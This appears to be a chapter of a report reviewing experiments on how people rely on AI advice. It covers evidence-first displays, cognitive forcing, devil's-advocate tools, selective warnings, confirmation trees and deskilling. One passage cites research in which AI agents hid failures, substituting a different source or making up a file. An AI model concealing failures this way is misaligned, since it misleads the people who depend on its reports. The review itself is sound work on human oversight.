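The weight is positive when the evidence supports the hypothesis and negative when it counts against it. A stopped pump will be cold by 03:00 whether or not it is sound, so a cold reading is equally likely either way and has zero weight. Suppose the bearing had a 20% chance of still being at 79 °C if the grease had worked, and an 80% chance if it hadn't. The 79 °C entry then divides the odds that B is fit by four. If the fitter's opinion is 1.5 times as likely when B is fit as when it isn't, and is independent of the temperature reading, a supervisor who began with even odds should end with about a 27% probability that B is fit.

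In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to judge whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price from six features, such as its age and location. One group saw a model's prediction and the weight each feature carried in it. Another saw the same weights without the prediction. A third saw the weights for all three prices and no prediction. The third group made more accurate decisions than the other two. Its decisions also matched fewer of the model's wrong predictions than those of the group shown the prediction, though they matched slightly fewer of the right ones too.

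The third group had also seen the evidence on three hypotheses, while the others had seen it on one. No group got the full set of weights together with the prediction, so the benefit may have come from the extra evidence rather than from withholding the recommendation. If all the prices are equally likely to begin with, the model predicts the one with the highest total weight, so anyone who added up the weights could recover the hidden prediction. Readers can still disregard individual items of evidence. Le and colleagues give the example of a clinician who disregards dense hair in a picture of a skin lesion, although the model has given it a high weight.

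### Equal accuracy, different thresholds

Benk and Miller found no such gain in accuracy. They showed 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words, some of them deliberately misleading, and asked whether a particular theme was present. Each person did ten rounds with feedback and ten without. GPT-4 generated the AI's output in advance and was right 70% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work without AI or with one of four kinds of AI help.

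Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the five groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, and those given only a recommendation took the shortest, at 28.9 seconds. For someone who makes 200 such decisions a day, the difference comes to more than an hour.

The groups did differ in their criterion. A negative number in the table means that people needed less evidence than the group without AI before saying yes.

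| Help from the AI | Change in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Tools for exploring the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias", but "bias" is hard to defend. On this scale, where zero is neutral, people without AI had a baseline of 1.16, so they were very reluctant to say yes. Recommendations moved people towards neutral, but even the largest shift left them on the cautious side.

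For example, a person with a sensitivity of 1 and a criterion of 1.16 says yes to about 25% of the themes that are present and 5% of those that aren't. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 raises these figures to 37% and 9%. If half the themes are present, the person makes slightly fewer total mistakes with the lower criterion. The change does harm only if a false yes is more than about 2.7 times as serious as a miss, or if few themes are present.

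Both conditions may hold in Benk and Miller's example, in which a forensic analyst searches thousands of files for a suspect and a false match could lead to a false accusation. In cancer screening, where a miss can be fatal, the standard of proof people apply without a recommendation would be more worrying than the one they apply with it. The experiment gives cause for concern in either setting, because the recommendation changed how much proof people wanted even though nobody had decided that it should.

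The result also supports evidence-first output less strongly than it appears to. The group without a recommendation did not clearly differ from the group without AI, but its difference from the group with a bare recommendation (−0.09 against −0.19) could also be due to chance. Only the group with an explained recommendation clearly differed from the others. People who had both a recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives had about the same threshold as those with the recommendation alone. Putting an evidence panel beside a recommendation may therefore do little to offset its influence.

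### Who opens the evidence?

Showing evidence helps only the people who read it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims to assess, each with an AI verdict, and half the verdicts were wrong. Two documents on which the AI had based each verdict were one click away on the same screen. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

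Participants read far more than earlier work on AI summaries would suggest: 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. They used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% when it was wrong, so they made the appropriate choice in about 69% of cases. However, every group had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much worse people would have done without them. Participants who chose "more research" also didn't have to do it, whereas an operator would.

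Some participants also got a written explanation, and 55% to 57% of them opened all the evidence, compared with 83% of those without one. But all the groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. People without an explanation used right verdicts 37 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the gap was 37 and 39 points for the two kinds of explanation. The explanations quoted or summarised the documents, which may be why reading less of the originals did no measurable harm.

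*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) studied evidence in the more usual form of links to sources. The 308 participants answered eight hard yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that was right on four. The AI's answers came with an explanation, links, both or neither. Everyone had links for four of the questions, but 189 people never clicked on one, and only 45 clicked every time.

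Convenience probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. A link takes the reader to another page, which may be long, while Warren and colleagues' documents opened in place. But Warren and colleagues also asked people after each claim which information they had used, which may have reminded them to look at the documents.

The table shows how often Kim and colleagues' participants agreed with the AI. The last two columns show how many questions people would get right at these rates if the AI were right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, or 90% of the time. The 90% figures assume that people would react to each answer as they did in the experiment.

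| What came with the answer | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | Correct, AI right 50% | Correct, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Sources alone protected people best against wrong answers. But people agreed with right answers less often than when they also had an explanation, and that loss matters more as the AI improves. On these figures, adding an explanation to the sources improves overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. All four formats fall well short of the 90% that people would score by accepting every answer. The researchers chose unusually hard questions, each of which fewer than half of people could answer, so the exact threshold won't apply to professionals.

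When the AI was wrong, most people who opened a source still got the question wrong, although the sources were real, relevant and generally accurate. People who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. Part of this modest gap may reflect the sort of person who clicks.

### Making a check cheaper than the task

People's reluctance to check may be a fairly reasonable response to the work involved. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that an explanation helps when checking it takes much less effort than doing the task. Across five experiments, 731 people looked for the true exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI, which was right 80% of the time in most of the experiments. In some versions, the AI also highlighted its path. When the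 AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so a person could catch the error by following it.

In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), the highlighted path reduced over-reliance. In smaller mazes it made no clear difference, presumably because people could solve those almost as easily themselves. Written directions such as "left, up, right" contained the same information but did not help even in the largest mazes, since the reader had to trace every step. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people tried it. Over-reliance also fell when the bonus for each correct maze rose from one cent to 50.

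The earlier model of a worker paid to catch a tool's errors, in which effort equals the bonus R times the tool's error rate p, can include this effect. If the interface multiplies the cost of effort by k, the worker chooses:

e = R × p ÷ k

If errors become ten times rarer, an interface that cuts the effort of checking to a tenth keeps checking just as worthwhile. This is a much more attractive remedy than a tenfold bonus for catching errors, and it works for conscientious people with other urgent work as well as for people who only want the money.

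*You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found that explanations reduced over-reliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. This seems to contradict the maze experiments, but those used a different kind of explanation. Anyone can see that a line crosses a wall, even in a maze they couldn't solve. Zhang and colleagues used explanations based on the features behind a prediction, and a reader has to know how those features should affect the answer to spot a mistake. Whether explanations reduce over-reliance depends less on how hard the task is than on whether someone who can't do it can still check the answer.

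Experts have an advantage here because they often have their own answer to compare with the system's. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a tool that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Technical explanations of the model did not satisfy the clinicians. They came to trust it when a simple graph let them compare its predictions with their own assessments. But the trial involved only three clinicians and nine infants, and their trust doesn't show that they would have caught a wrong prediction.

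People can fail to make even an easy check. Three of the wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment came with explanations that contradicted them. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which is roughly half. People still agreed with these answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Lower agreement is what one would expect, but the contradictions occurred in only three of the 12 questions, which may have differed in other ways too. Pointing out the contradiction, as the blue line did in the maze, would probably have helped more than leaving people to find it.

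### Two minutes to treat an injured child

Many operators have no time to explore hypotheses. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested evidence-first output in trauma care, where a team must decide within minutes whether an injured child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Thirty-five clinicians from six American health systems each worked through 12 simulated cases. A voice reported the findings for about 90 seconds on average, and the clinician then had another 30 seconds to answer.

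In some cases a display collected the findings as they came in and marked abnormal vital signs. In others it also gave a risk estimate and a recommendation at the end, and the recommendations were right 75% of the time. In the remaining cases the clinicians had no display.

Across 816 decisions, the odds of a correct answer were 1.80 times as high with information and a recommendation as with no display (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, they were 1.26 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance (0.79 to 1.98). The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive, so the study doesn't establish that adding the recommendation helped.

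The recommendation is also unlikely to have produced the whole benefit. In 103 of the 306 decisions with a correct recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared, and in only 15 the clinician changed a wrong answer to a right one afterward. When clinicians settled on a final answer before the recommendation was due, they were right 64% of the time in those cases, compared with 55% in cases with information alone. Chance or differences between the cases may explain part of that gap.

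The experiment does counter the objection that reviewing evidence takes too long, at least for this design. Neither display slowed the clinicians down, whereas Benk and Miller's participants took much longer without a recommendation. The trauma display added each finding as the team would have heard it, so the clinicians had nothing extra to explore. It may have helped them keep track of the case, but it did not prompt them to consider a diagnosis they had overlooked.

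### Selected evidence and withheld advice

Choosing which evidence to show also steers the reader. The trauma clinicians worried a good deal about over-relying on recommendations, but few worried about the collected findings, which one resident expected to be "pretty objective". Another saw that the display could put "emphasis on the wrong piece of information". In the pump example, a model that overlooked the words "stopped B" would list the cold bearing as evidence that the repair had worked. Because the table looked balanced, the supervisor might then trust it more than the original summary.

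Miller's skin tool has the same weakness at an earlier stage. It narrows seven diagnoses to three, and a doctor who considers only those three will never see the evidence for a fourth that the tool wrongly set aside. Recommendations depend on the same kind of selection, but readers may be less wary of it in evidence-first output. Letting the operator ask about any option and placing each item beside the original entry would both help. Mastrianni and colleagues also suggest showing what is missing. Their own display left out findings that the team had not yet collected, although a missing finding can be a good reason to wait.

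The more serious objection is that withholding a good recommendation reduces accuracy. When Warren and colleagues first piloted their task, they asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question. Ignoring the AI does no harm if the reader can interpret the evidence as well as the AI can. But Microsoft's diagnostic system far outperformed physicians. With a tool like that, a physician who saw only the evidence would have to make up most of the gap by reading it well, and nothing in these experiments suggests that people could do so.

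This is a strong argument against showing evidence *instead of* a recommendation when the tool is much better than its user. It is a weaker argument against showing evidence *before* a recommendation, since the operator still gets the tool's answer. The trauma study tested something close to that arrangement, and it was the only one in the study that clearly beat working without AI. But the study doesn't show that the order was responsible. To test that, researchers would have to give everyone the same evidence and recommendation and vary only which came first.

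## Output that challenges the user or asks for a judgement first

Evidence-first output still relies on operators to look for flaws in a recommendation, and many don't. A more forceful approach makes them think, either by asking for their own answer before showing the tool's or by confronting them with an objection.

### Four designs for one decision

The table applies four such designs to the day supervisor's decision about whether to release cooling pump A. Pump B has cooled down only because the night shift switched it off.

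| Design | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| The user commits first | The screen shows the log and asks for a decision and a reason. The supervisor enters "Release A, B has cooled". Only then does the tool's advice appear: "Keep A. B has been off since 22:50." |
| The tool criticises its own answer | "Release A as planned. *This assumes the grease cured B, which may have cooled for another reason.*" |
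| The tool argues against the user's answer | The supervisor enters "Release A" and reads: "What if B overheats once A is in pieces?" Had the supervisor entered "Keep A", the reply would have been: "What if A's old seal fails first?" |
| The tool warns selectively | "Release A as planned" appears with a red light and the note "Other models disagree". Most of the morning's other recommendations have a green light. |

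*Cognitive forcing* is any interface step that makes people think before they accept advice, such as asking for their own answer first. Researchers use *provocations* for short criticisms of a tool's own suggestions, and *devil's advocate* for a tool that argues against whatever the user or group believes.

### Answering before the tool does

The best-known test of cognitive forcing, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates ChatGPT. The researchers showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others first had to click a button, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer, which they could then revise.

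The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the table combines them. It shows how often people picked the right ingredient. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of right answers, though people still did far worse than those working without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, apparently because forcing also made people a little less likely to accept good suggestions. If people reacted the same way to a tool that was right 95% of the time, forcing would lower their accuracy from about 69% to 65%. Forcing could still be worthwhile where missing an error is much more serious than rejecting a good suggestion.

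Buçinca and colleagues report that forcing helped most among people who enjoy demanding thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But the two groups gained almost equally on picking the ingredient alone, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. Whether forcing mainly benefits people who enjoy demanding thought therefore depends on the measure.

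Users tended to like and trust the system less when they did better at resisting its wrong suggestions. But average ratings were close. On a five-point scale of wanting to use the system often, forcing designs scored 3.62 and immediate suggestions scored 3.78, a difference that could be chance. Users did find the forcing designs more complex, though.

Later work suggests that the effect of the extra step depends on what it asks people to do. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A version of the step called "Assumptions" reduced over-reliance most, without adding to the mental load. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people engaged with the forcing step when they felt able to reason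 out the answer themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI. If operators behave the same way at work, the step will help them least on the cases they find hardest.

In a trial with 70 American physicians, those who answered before seeing an AI's advice did no better than those who had the AI from the start. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave one group a customised GPT-4 at the beginning of each case. The other group answered using conventional resources, pasted their answers into the model, and then read its opinion and how it compared with theirs. The group that started with the AI scored 85% and the other group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that started with the AI scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

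The model alone scored about as well as the better group, and nobody had planted errors in its advice, so physicians who followed it closely usually did well. The trial therefore doesn't show whether committing to an answer first protects people from bad advice, but physicians who had committed were willing to revise. After they read the AI's opinion, their scores on diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, nearly always by a single point.

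In the trial, Everett and colleagues instructed the model to analyse each case before considering the physician's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced the analysis anyway. A second opinion is worth much less if the first one influenced it. The simple fix is to send the model the case without the physician's answer.

### Criticism attached to the suggestion

*It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested provocations, which are short criticisms of an AI's suggestions, with 24 people who shortlisted either charity grants or films. An AI suggested criteria for ranking the options, and half the participants also saw a provocation for each criterion. One participant realised from a provocation that a newer charity might not have had time to build a track record. Another had assumed that box-office takings were a sign of quality and reconsidered how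 much weight to give them.

These accounts are the study's main evidence, since most of its numbers were inconclusive. Shortlists varied more between people who saw provocations. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the median similarity for charities was 0.30 with provocations and 0.47 without them. For films, it was 0.55 with provocations and 0.77 without them. With six people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. There was also no correct shortlist, so greater variety doesn't show better judgement.

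On one questionnaire item, however, people who saw provocations agreed less strongly that they had considered whether the AI might be wrong (an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.1). Drosos and colleagues take this as a possible sign of over-reliance on the provocations themselves. A user who sees the tool criticise each suggestion may reasonably feel that somebody has already checked it. But the researchers compared at least 30 questionnaire items, so one or two differences this large would be likely by chance.

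Participants also compared provocations to cookie notices. One participant was "used to seeing fluff" and ignoring it, and people who knew the subject sometimes learned nothing from the provocations. To avoid this, provocations would need to be specific to the case, which requires the model to identify what it missed the first time. A model that overlooked "stopped B" when it recommended releasing pump A could easily overlook it again when asked for the weaknesses of its advice. When the consultants in the earlier study questioned GPT-4's answers, it mostly produced more arguments for those answers.

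### A tool that always objects

A tool that objects to the user's answer avoids some of this, because it doesn't propose an answer of its own. In *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 140 people sorted short news items into business, entertainment or politics, which they could do with about 80% accuracy unaided. Everyone answered first, then saw the AI's recommendation, the evidence for and against each category, or a devil's advocate's arguments against their own answer. The devil's advocate argued against their answer even when the AI agreed with it.

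People did best with plain recommendations when the AI was right 90% of the time. When it was right 65% of the time, people made fewer mistakes with the devil's advocate than with recommendations on items the AI got wrong, but more on items it got right. They were significantly more accurate with the evidence for and against each category than with the devil's advocate.

A little algebra shows why constant objection is so hard to make useful. Suppose a person is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. Let *f* be the chance that an objection makes them abandon a right answer, and *g* the chance that it makes them correct a wrong one. If the tool always objects, their accuracy changes by:

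0.2g − 0.8f

Objections then help only if they are more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Now suppose the tool is right 90% of the time, makes its mistakes independently of the person's, and objects only when it disagrees. The change becomes:

0.18g − 0.08f

This is positive as long as *g* exceeds about 0.44 times *f*. Someone who gave in to every objection would fall from 80% to 20% accuracy with the tool that always objects, and rise to 90% with the one that objects only when it disagrees. Because the first tool always objects, its objections don't indicate whether the user is wrong, so its usefulness depends on how good its arguments are and how well the user can judge them.

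Constant objection is easier to justify in groups, where people may keep quiet about doubts they already have. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), 120 small groups, 350 people in all, predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each group saw an AI's prediction. In most groups, GPT-3.5 also acted as devil's advocate, challenging either that prediction or the majority's view. It either raised three criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

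Only the version of the devil's advocate that challenged the AI's prediction throughout the discussion made groups significantly more accurate than groups without one. This is weak evidence, because the result was barely significant (p = 0.047) and was the best of four. These groups made the most accurate decisions, but their members gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork.

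The researchers had deliberately trained the predicting AI on data that left out Black defendants with few previous offences. In the experiment's pool of cases, it was right about only 37.5% of these defendants, compared with 62.5% of the others. But the challenges led to improvement mainly in the other defendants' cases, and helped less with the group the AI got wrong more often.

Challenges from an AI can also affect who speaks in a group. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and had a language model post counterarguments at intervals. This improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In another version, the junior could privately send the model an objection to reword and post as its own. Juniors then took part more but felt less safe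 and less satisfied. The study did not measure whether groups reached better decisions. In an earlier study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior was relieved not to be the only dissenter, while another thought the AI wasn't worth the energy if the outcome was the same.

### Warning only where an error is likely

The algebra suggests objecting only to answers that are probably wrong. Qazi and colleagues tried this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up to their trial in which flawed advice lowered physicians' scores by 14 points. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases.

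A randomly chosen group also saw two cues. One gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations. The other gave an accuracy rating for the particular case, averaged from three language models of different families and shown with a traffic light. Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points in those cases.

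This is the most encouraging result for any of the four designs, because the trial involved professionals, used a fairly recent model and included a comparison with the same flawed advice. It tested the two cues together, so it doesn't show how much the traffic light contributed. There are also two reasons to expect a smaller benefit in a hospital.

One is that errors would be much rarer. Suppose a warning system flags 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of its warnings are justified. If only 5% are wrong, then out of 1,000 recommendations it flags 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 right ones, so 30% of its warnings are justified. A physician who finds that most red lights are false alarms will start clicking through them. The system also gives a green light to the ten errors it misses, which may make physicians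 more likely to accept them than if there were no light.

The other reason is that the errors were planted in ChatGPT's advice, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes. A natural error may come from a misleading symptom or a mistake common in medical writing, either of which could mislead ChatGPT and all three raters. Using different model families probably reduces this problem, but only a trial with naturally occurring errors could show by how much.

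### Two judgements kept apart

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which the operator gets no AI advice. A person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also works without AI, breaks the tie.

They tested it on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 yes-or-no decisions, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy images and faked videos. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice on all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The gain was 8 points for the least accurate third of people and 1.9 for the most accurate third.

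The reason is how people treat advice that contradicts them. Out of every 1,000 cases, the AI disagreed with the first person in about 340. It was right in about 210 of these and wrong in about 130. The table shows how many of these disagreements end in a correct decision, using Berger and colleagues' average rates.

| Who settles the disagreement | AI right (210) | AI wrong (130) | Correct in total |
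|---|---|---|---|
| The first person, after seeing the advice | 71 | 104 | 175 |
| A second person, without seeing it | 149 | 61 | 210 |

People who saw the advice mostly kept their own answer. They adopted correct advice only 34% of the time, and they gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 20% of the time. The second person had no earlier answer to defend, so they agreed with the AI far more often, whether it was right or wrong. The tree therefore catches fewer of the AI's errors than advice does, and it does better overall only because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

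If all three judgements are independent, and people are right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, the tree is right with probability:

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is, and where only the AI is. Rearranging this shows that the tree beats the AI alone when:

(h ÷ (1 − h))² > a ÷ (1 − a)

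People who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so the tree improves on any AI with odds below 16 to 1, or about 94% accuracy. For people who are right 70% of the time, the limit is about 84%. Above the limit, an organisation that cares only about accuracy should use the AI's answer.

The judgements in the data were not fully independent. The second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right but only 47% of the time when it was wrong, so cases that were hard for the AI evidently tended to be hard for people too. Keeping the judgements separate prevents the person from copying the AI's error, but the same misleading clue can still lead both to the same wrong answer, which nobody then checks because they agree.

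The method also takes more work. Someone has to judge every case from scratch, and 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the data set, needed a second person. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) finds that the method still needs 28% to 44% fewer human decisions than a majority vote among people. An organisation should probably save its best people for breaking ties, because when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third, the first person would have done better with ordinary advice.

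Berger and colleagues recombined decisions that people had already made alone, so nobody in the study worked in a tree. A real tie-breaker would know that the case had caused a disagreement and might take more care, while a first reader might take less care knowing that someone else might check. The method also needs a short list of possible answers. It would suit the decision whether to release pump A, but two summaries of the night's log can't simply be matched and counted.

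### Whether the prompts protect skill

Someone who answers first, or works in a confirmation tree, keeps practising the whole task. That should help preserve the skill, but the experiments measured only decisions made with the help available, not what people could do later without it. De Jong raises the possibility that designs that prompt reflection could have the opposite effect, because a professional who questions answers only when prompted may lose the habit of doing so unprompted. If the tool were removed, that professional would have neither its advice nor the habit.

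This is a hypothesis, and it applies to some prompts more than others. "What would make this wrong?" leaves the operator to find the objection, whereas "B may have cooled because it was off" supplies it. The second prompt is more useful for the immediate task, but it does the part of the job that the operator most needs to practise. Employers have a reason to drop both kinds, because prompts take time and, as de Jong points out, a competing tool without them will look faster.

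The best evidence that prompts can help people learn comes from prompts about how people use the tool, not about whether a particular answer is right. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had 704 people practise fractions, most of them with an assistant that would give the full solution if asked. Between problems, some participants read feedback on how much help they had requested and what that implied for their skill. This feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for full solutions and raised the odds of success on a later unaided test by a factor of 1.51. Someone who would otherwise have solved 70% of the test problems would solve about 78% with the feedback. Offering more points for using less help had no detectable effect on either outcome.

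But the test came straight after the practice, and none of the experiments on these four designs, or on the confirmation tree, measured unaided skill months later. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review from October, finds that research on AI and skill mostly covers minutes to weeks. The closest de Jong comes to citing long-term evidence is a study by Riedl and Bogert, who followed chess players over time and found that whether they improved or stagnated depended on how they used AI feedback. Those players chose how to use it, so the better learners may simply have made better choices. A long-term trial of these designs would have to remove the prompts as well as the advice before the final test, or it would miss the loss de Jong describes.

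## Weighing the designs: the case for preserving judgement, premise by premise

No long trial has compared these designs, so anyone who has to choose one now must reason from shorter experiments. The argument for designs that keep operators thinking rests on five premises:

1. Advisory tools make mistakes that their text doesn't reveal.
2. Operators can catch some of those mistakes.
3. Catching them takes independent judgement.
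4. Fluent recommendations weaken that judgement.
5. Evidence-first or challenge-generating output preserves it at an acceptable cost.

The argument needs all five, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Mistakes that the text hides

The premise about hidden mistakes is the safest. The summary of the pump log omitted the fact that mattered, even though every sentence in it was true. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, hid failures by replacing a source they couldn't open with another or by making up a file.

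Some text does include a warning that it may be wrong. Readers were better at judging answers when phrases such as "I am not sure" matched the model's own probability of being right. The premise therefore applies only to mistakes that come without a warning, and its importance depends on how common those are.

### Catching mistakes without spoiling good answers

People catch some errors. The students in the cockpit experiment caught five or six of the aid's twelve failures. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give the example of a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human who looks at the video and sees no weapon. They argue that people also notice morally relevant details that nobody could write into a system's rules. That may well be true of decisions to use force, but noticing such details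 helps much less in reading a mammogram.

People who override wrong answers also override right ones, so catching some errors isn't enough. Suppose an operator catches 40% of a tool's errors. If the tool is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, the operator corrects 20 errors and reduces the total only if they spoil fewer than 20 of the 950 right answers, or about 2%. If the tool is wrong in 10 cases, the limit falls to 0.4%. The more trusting of the two operators in the earlier 1,000-case example overrode 0.6% of right answers and caught 20% of wrong ones. With this more accurate tool, that operator would fix two errors and spoil about six right answers. The overrides are still worthwhile if a missed error is at least about three times as serious as a needless override, but the margin shrinks as tools improve.

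### Checks that need little judgement

The claim that catching errors takes independent judgement is too broad. People who could not solve a large maze could still see that a line crossed a wall. Software can also do some of the checking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't require judgement. For an outage request, one such check might be whether its dates clash with another outage. An employer will usually gain more from building that check than from keeping staff in practice at doing it by hand.

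An operator's independent judgement matters most when the summary omits something, as the pump log summary did, or when the operator knows something the tool was never given.

### The competence shadow

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, models safety engineering, a job that consists almost entirely of looking for what is missing. Safety engineers list everything that could go wrong with a machine, such as a robot that helps elderly people at home. An AI trained on general robotics literature might list mechanical failures and collisions but omit how a resident with dementia could respond to a warning signal. An engineer who starts from that list may overlook it too. Siddique calls this narrowing the competence shadow, and locates it in what the AI "prevents from being considered" rather than in what it presents.

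Four things reduce the engineer's ability to find hazards that the AI missed. The percentages are Siddique's illustrative guesses at how much ability remains after each.

| What happens | Ability that remains |
|---|---|
| The engineer thinks only of the kinds of hazard already listed | 80% |
| Most of the time goes on verifying the list, not on searching beyond it | 30% |
| The engineer doubts and drops hazards that the AI didn't mention | 70% |
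| Managers shorten the schedule because the AI's draft took minutes | 60% |

Siddique multiplies these, which leaves about 10%. An engineer who would find 85% of hazards alone then finds only 8.6% of those the AI missed. If the AI finds 65% of all hazards, the two together find:

0.65 + 0.35 × 0.086 = 0.68

The engineer would have done much better without the AI. Siddique compares this with three other ways of working.

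| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer, no AI | 85% |
| AI drafts, one engineer reviews | 68% |
| AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then pool their lists | 88% |
| One engineer lists hazards first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these values in real safety work, and the ranking is less reliable than it looks. The 88% depends on having three engineers. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84%, which is less than the 85% that engineer finds alone. This is impossible, because pooling two lists can't remove anything from either. The formula adds blind spots that the engineer shares with the AI but doesn't count them in the 85%.

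The 90% figure is calculated for an engineer who goes first and has as much time as before. Siddique's definition allows for time pressure in this workflow, but the calculation leaves it out. If managers cut the time as sharply as they do when the AI drafts first, the engineer finds 51% alone and the combined total falls to about 67%. Having the engineer go first may therefore gain nothing if the employer also halves the time allowed.

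The largest loss comes from the assumption that an engineer with 30% of the time for searching finds 30% as many new hazards. This is probably too pessimistic, because the first hour of a search usually turns up more than the last. But doubling the figure to 60% raises the total only from 68% to 71%. Siddique states that letting the AI draft first is safe once the AI finds 74% of hazards, but the formula gives 84%, nearly as many as the unaided engineer finds, because the reviewer adds so little under these assumptions.

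### Whether recommendations wear judgement down

There is good evidence that recommendations weaken judgement at the moment of decision, but the evidence for a long-run effect is poor. At MIT Solve, evaluators overrode wrong rejections half as often when an explanation was added. Siddique also cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond its abilities. But no experiment has isolated the effect of fluent prose, so a more defensible premise is that one-sided recommendations weaken judgement, especially when they include an explanation.

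Over months, the main worry is that delegating becomes a habit. When a tool gives a good answer, the user learns that the tool is reliable and that working the case out alone would not have been worth the effort. So the user delegates more, practises less and has still more reason to delegate next time. Good advice drives this loop, since people stop consulting a tool that keeps giving bad answers.

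Successful delegation quite likely encourages more delegation, which fits the feedback loop that Parasuraman and Manzey proposed for complacency. It is much more doubtful that this leads to a serious loss of judgement. People hand over navigation to maps and arithmetic to calculators, and mostly gain time for better things. The comparison is less reassuring for a general assistant, because it can take over deciding what to do, which is a far larger part of judgement than arithmetic. An operator who accepts a bad recommendation may also never discover the mistake, whereas a driver with a bad map soon does.

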